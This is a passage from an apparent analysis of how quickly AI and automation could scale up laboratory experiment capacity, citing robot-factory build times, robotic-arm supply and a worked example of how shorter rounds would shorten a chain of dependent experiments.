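| Robotic arms made per year, 2022–2025 | 8 years | Ordinary industrial demand |
| Established robot types after a surge in demand | 10–16 months (projected) | Emergency levels of investment |
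| A fully automated economy | 1–2 years (modelled) | Machines that build machines |

The two fastest cases came mainly from new methods, not from building more of the same laboratories. AI might therefore increase capacity most by inventing smaller or more parallel tests. But such inventions tend to help one kind of measurement at a time. For example, cheap sequencing did not speed up monkey breeding or patient recruitment.

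Building more of the same takes longer to start. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually at least two years in the West. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that people run the factories and leave out robots building robots, so growth could eventually be faster.

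Laboratories are unlikely to run short of robotic arms. Equipping 10,000 new laboratories with 20 arms each would take about a third of the arms made in 2025. Specialised instruments and the engineers who set them up are more likely to be scarce. With enough money and AI that could do most of the set-up, it seems plausible that capacity for standard tests on cells, molecules and powders could double every one to two years. This estimate is inferred from other industries rather than measured in laboratories. Capacity that depends on monkeys or large X-ray facilities would grow more slowly, and money and robots would not increase the number of people with a rare disease.

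Even very fast growth in capacity would shorten a chain of dependent experiments only moderately. If capacity doubled every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. A laboratory that can run only ten tests at a time would need ten 14-day rounds, or 140 days, to finish a project with ten dependent steps and ten options at each. With 1,000 times the capacity, it could test every combination of options for four steps at once and finish in three rounds, or 42 days. Fields with many independent questions would gain much more, because they could run 1,000 times as many projects at once.
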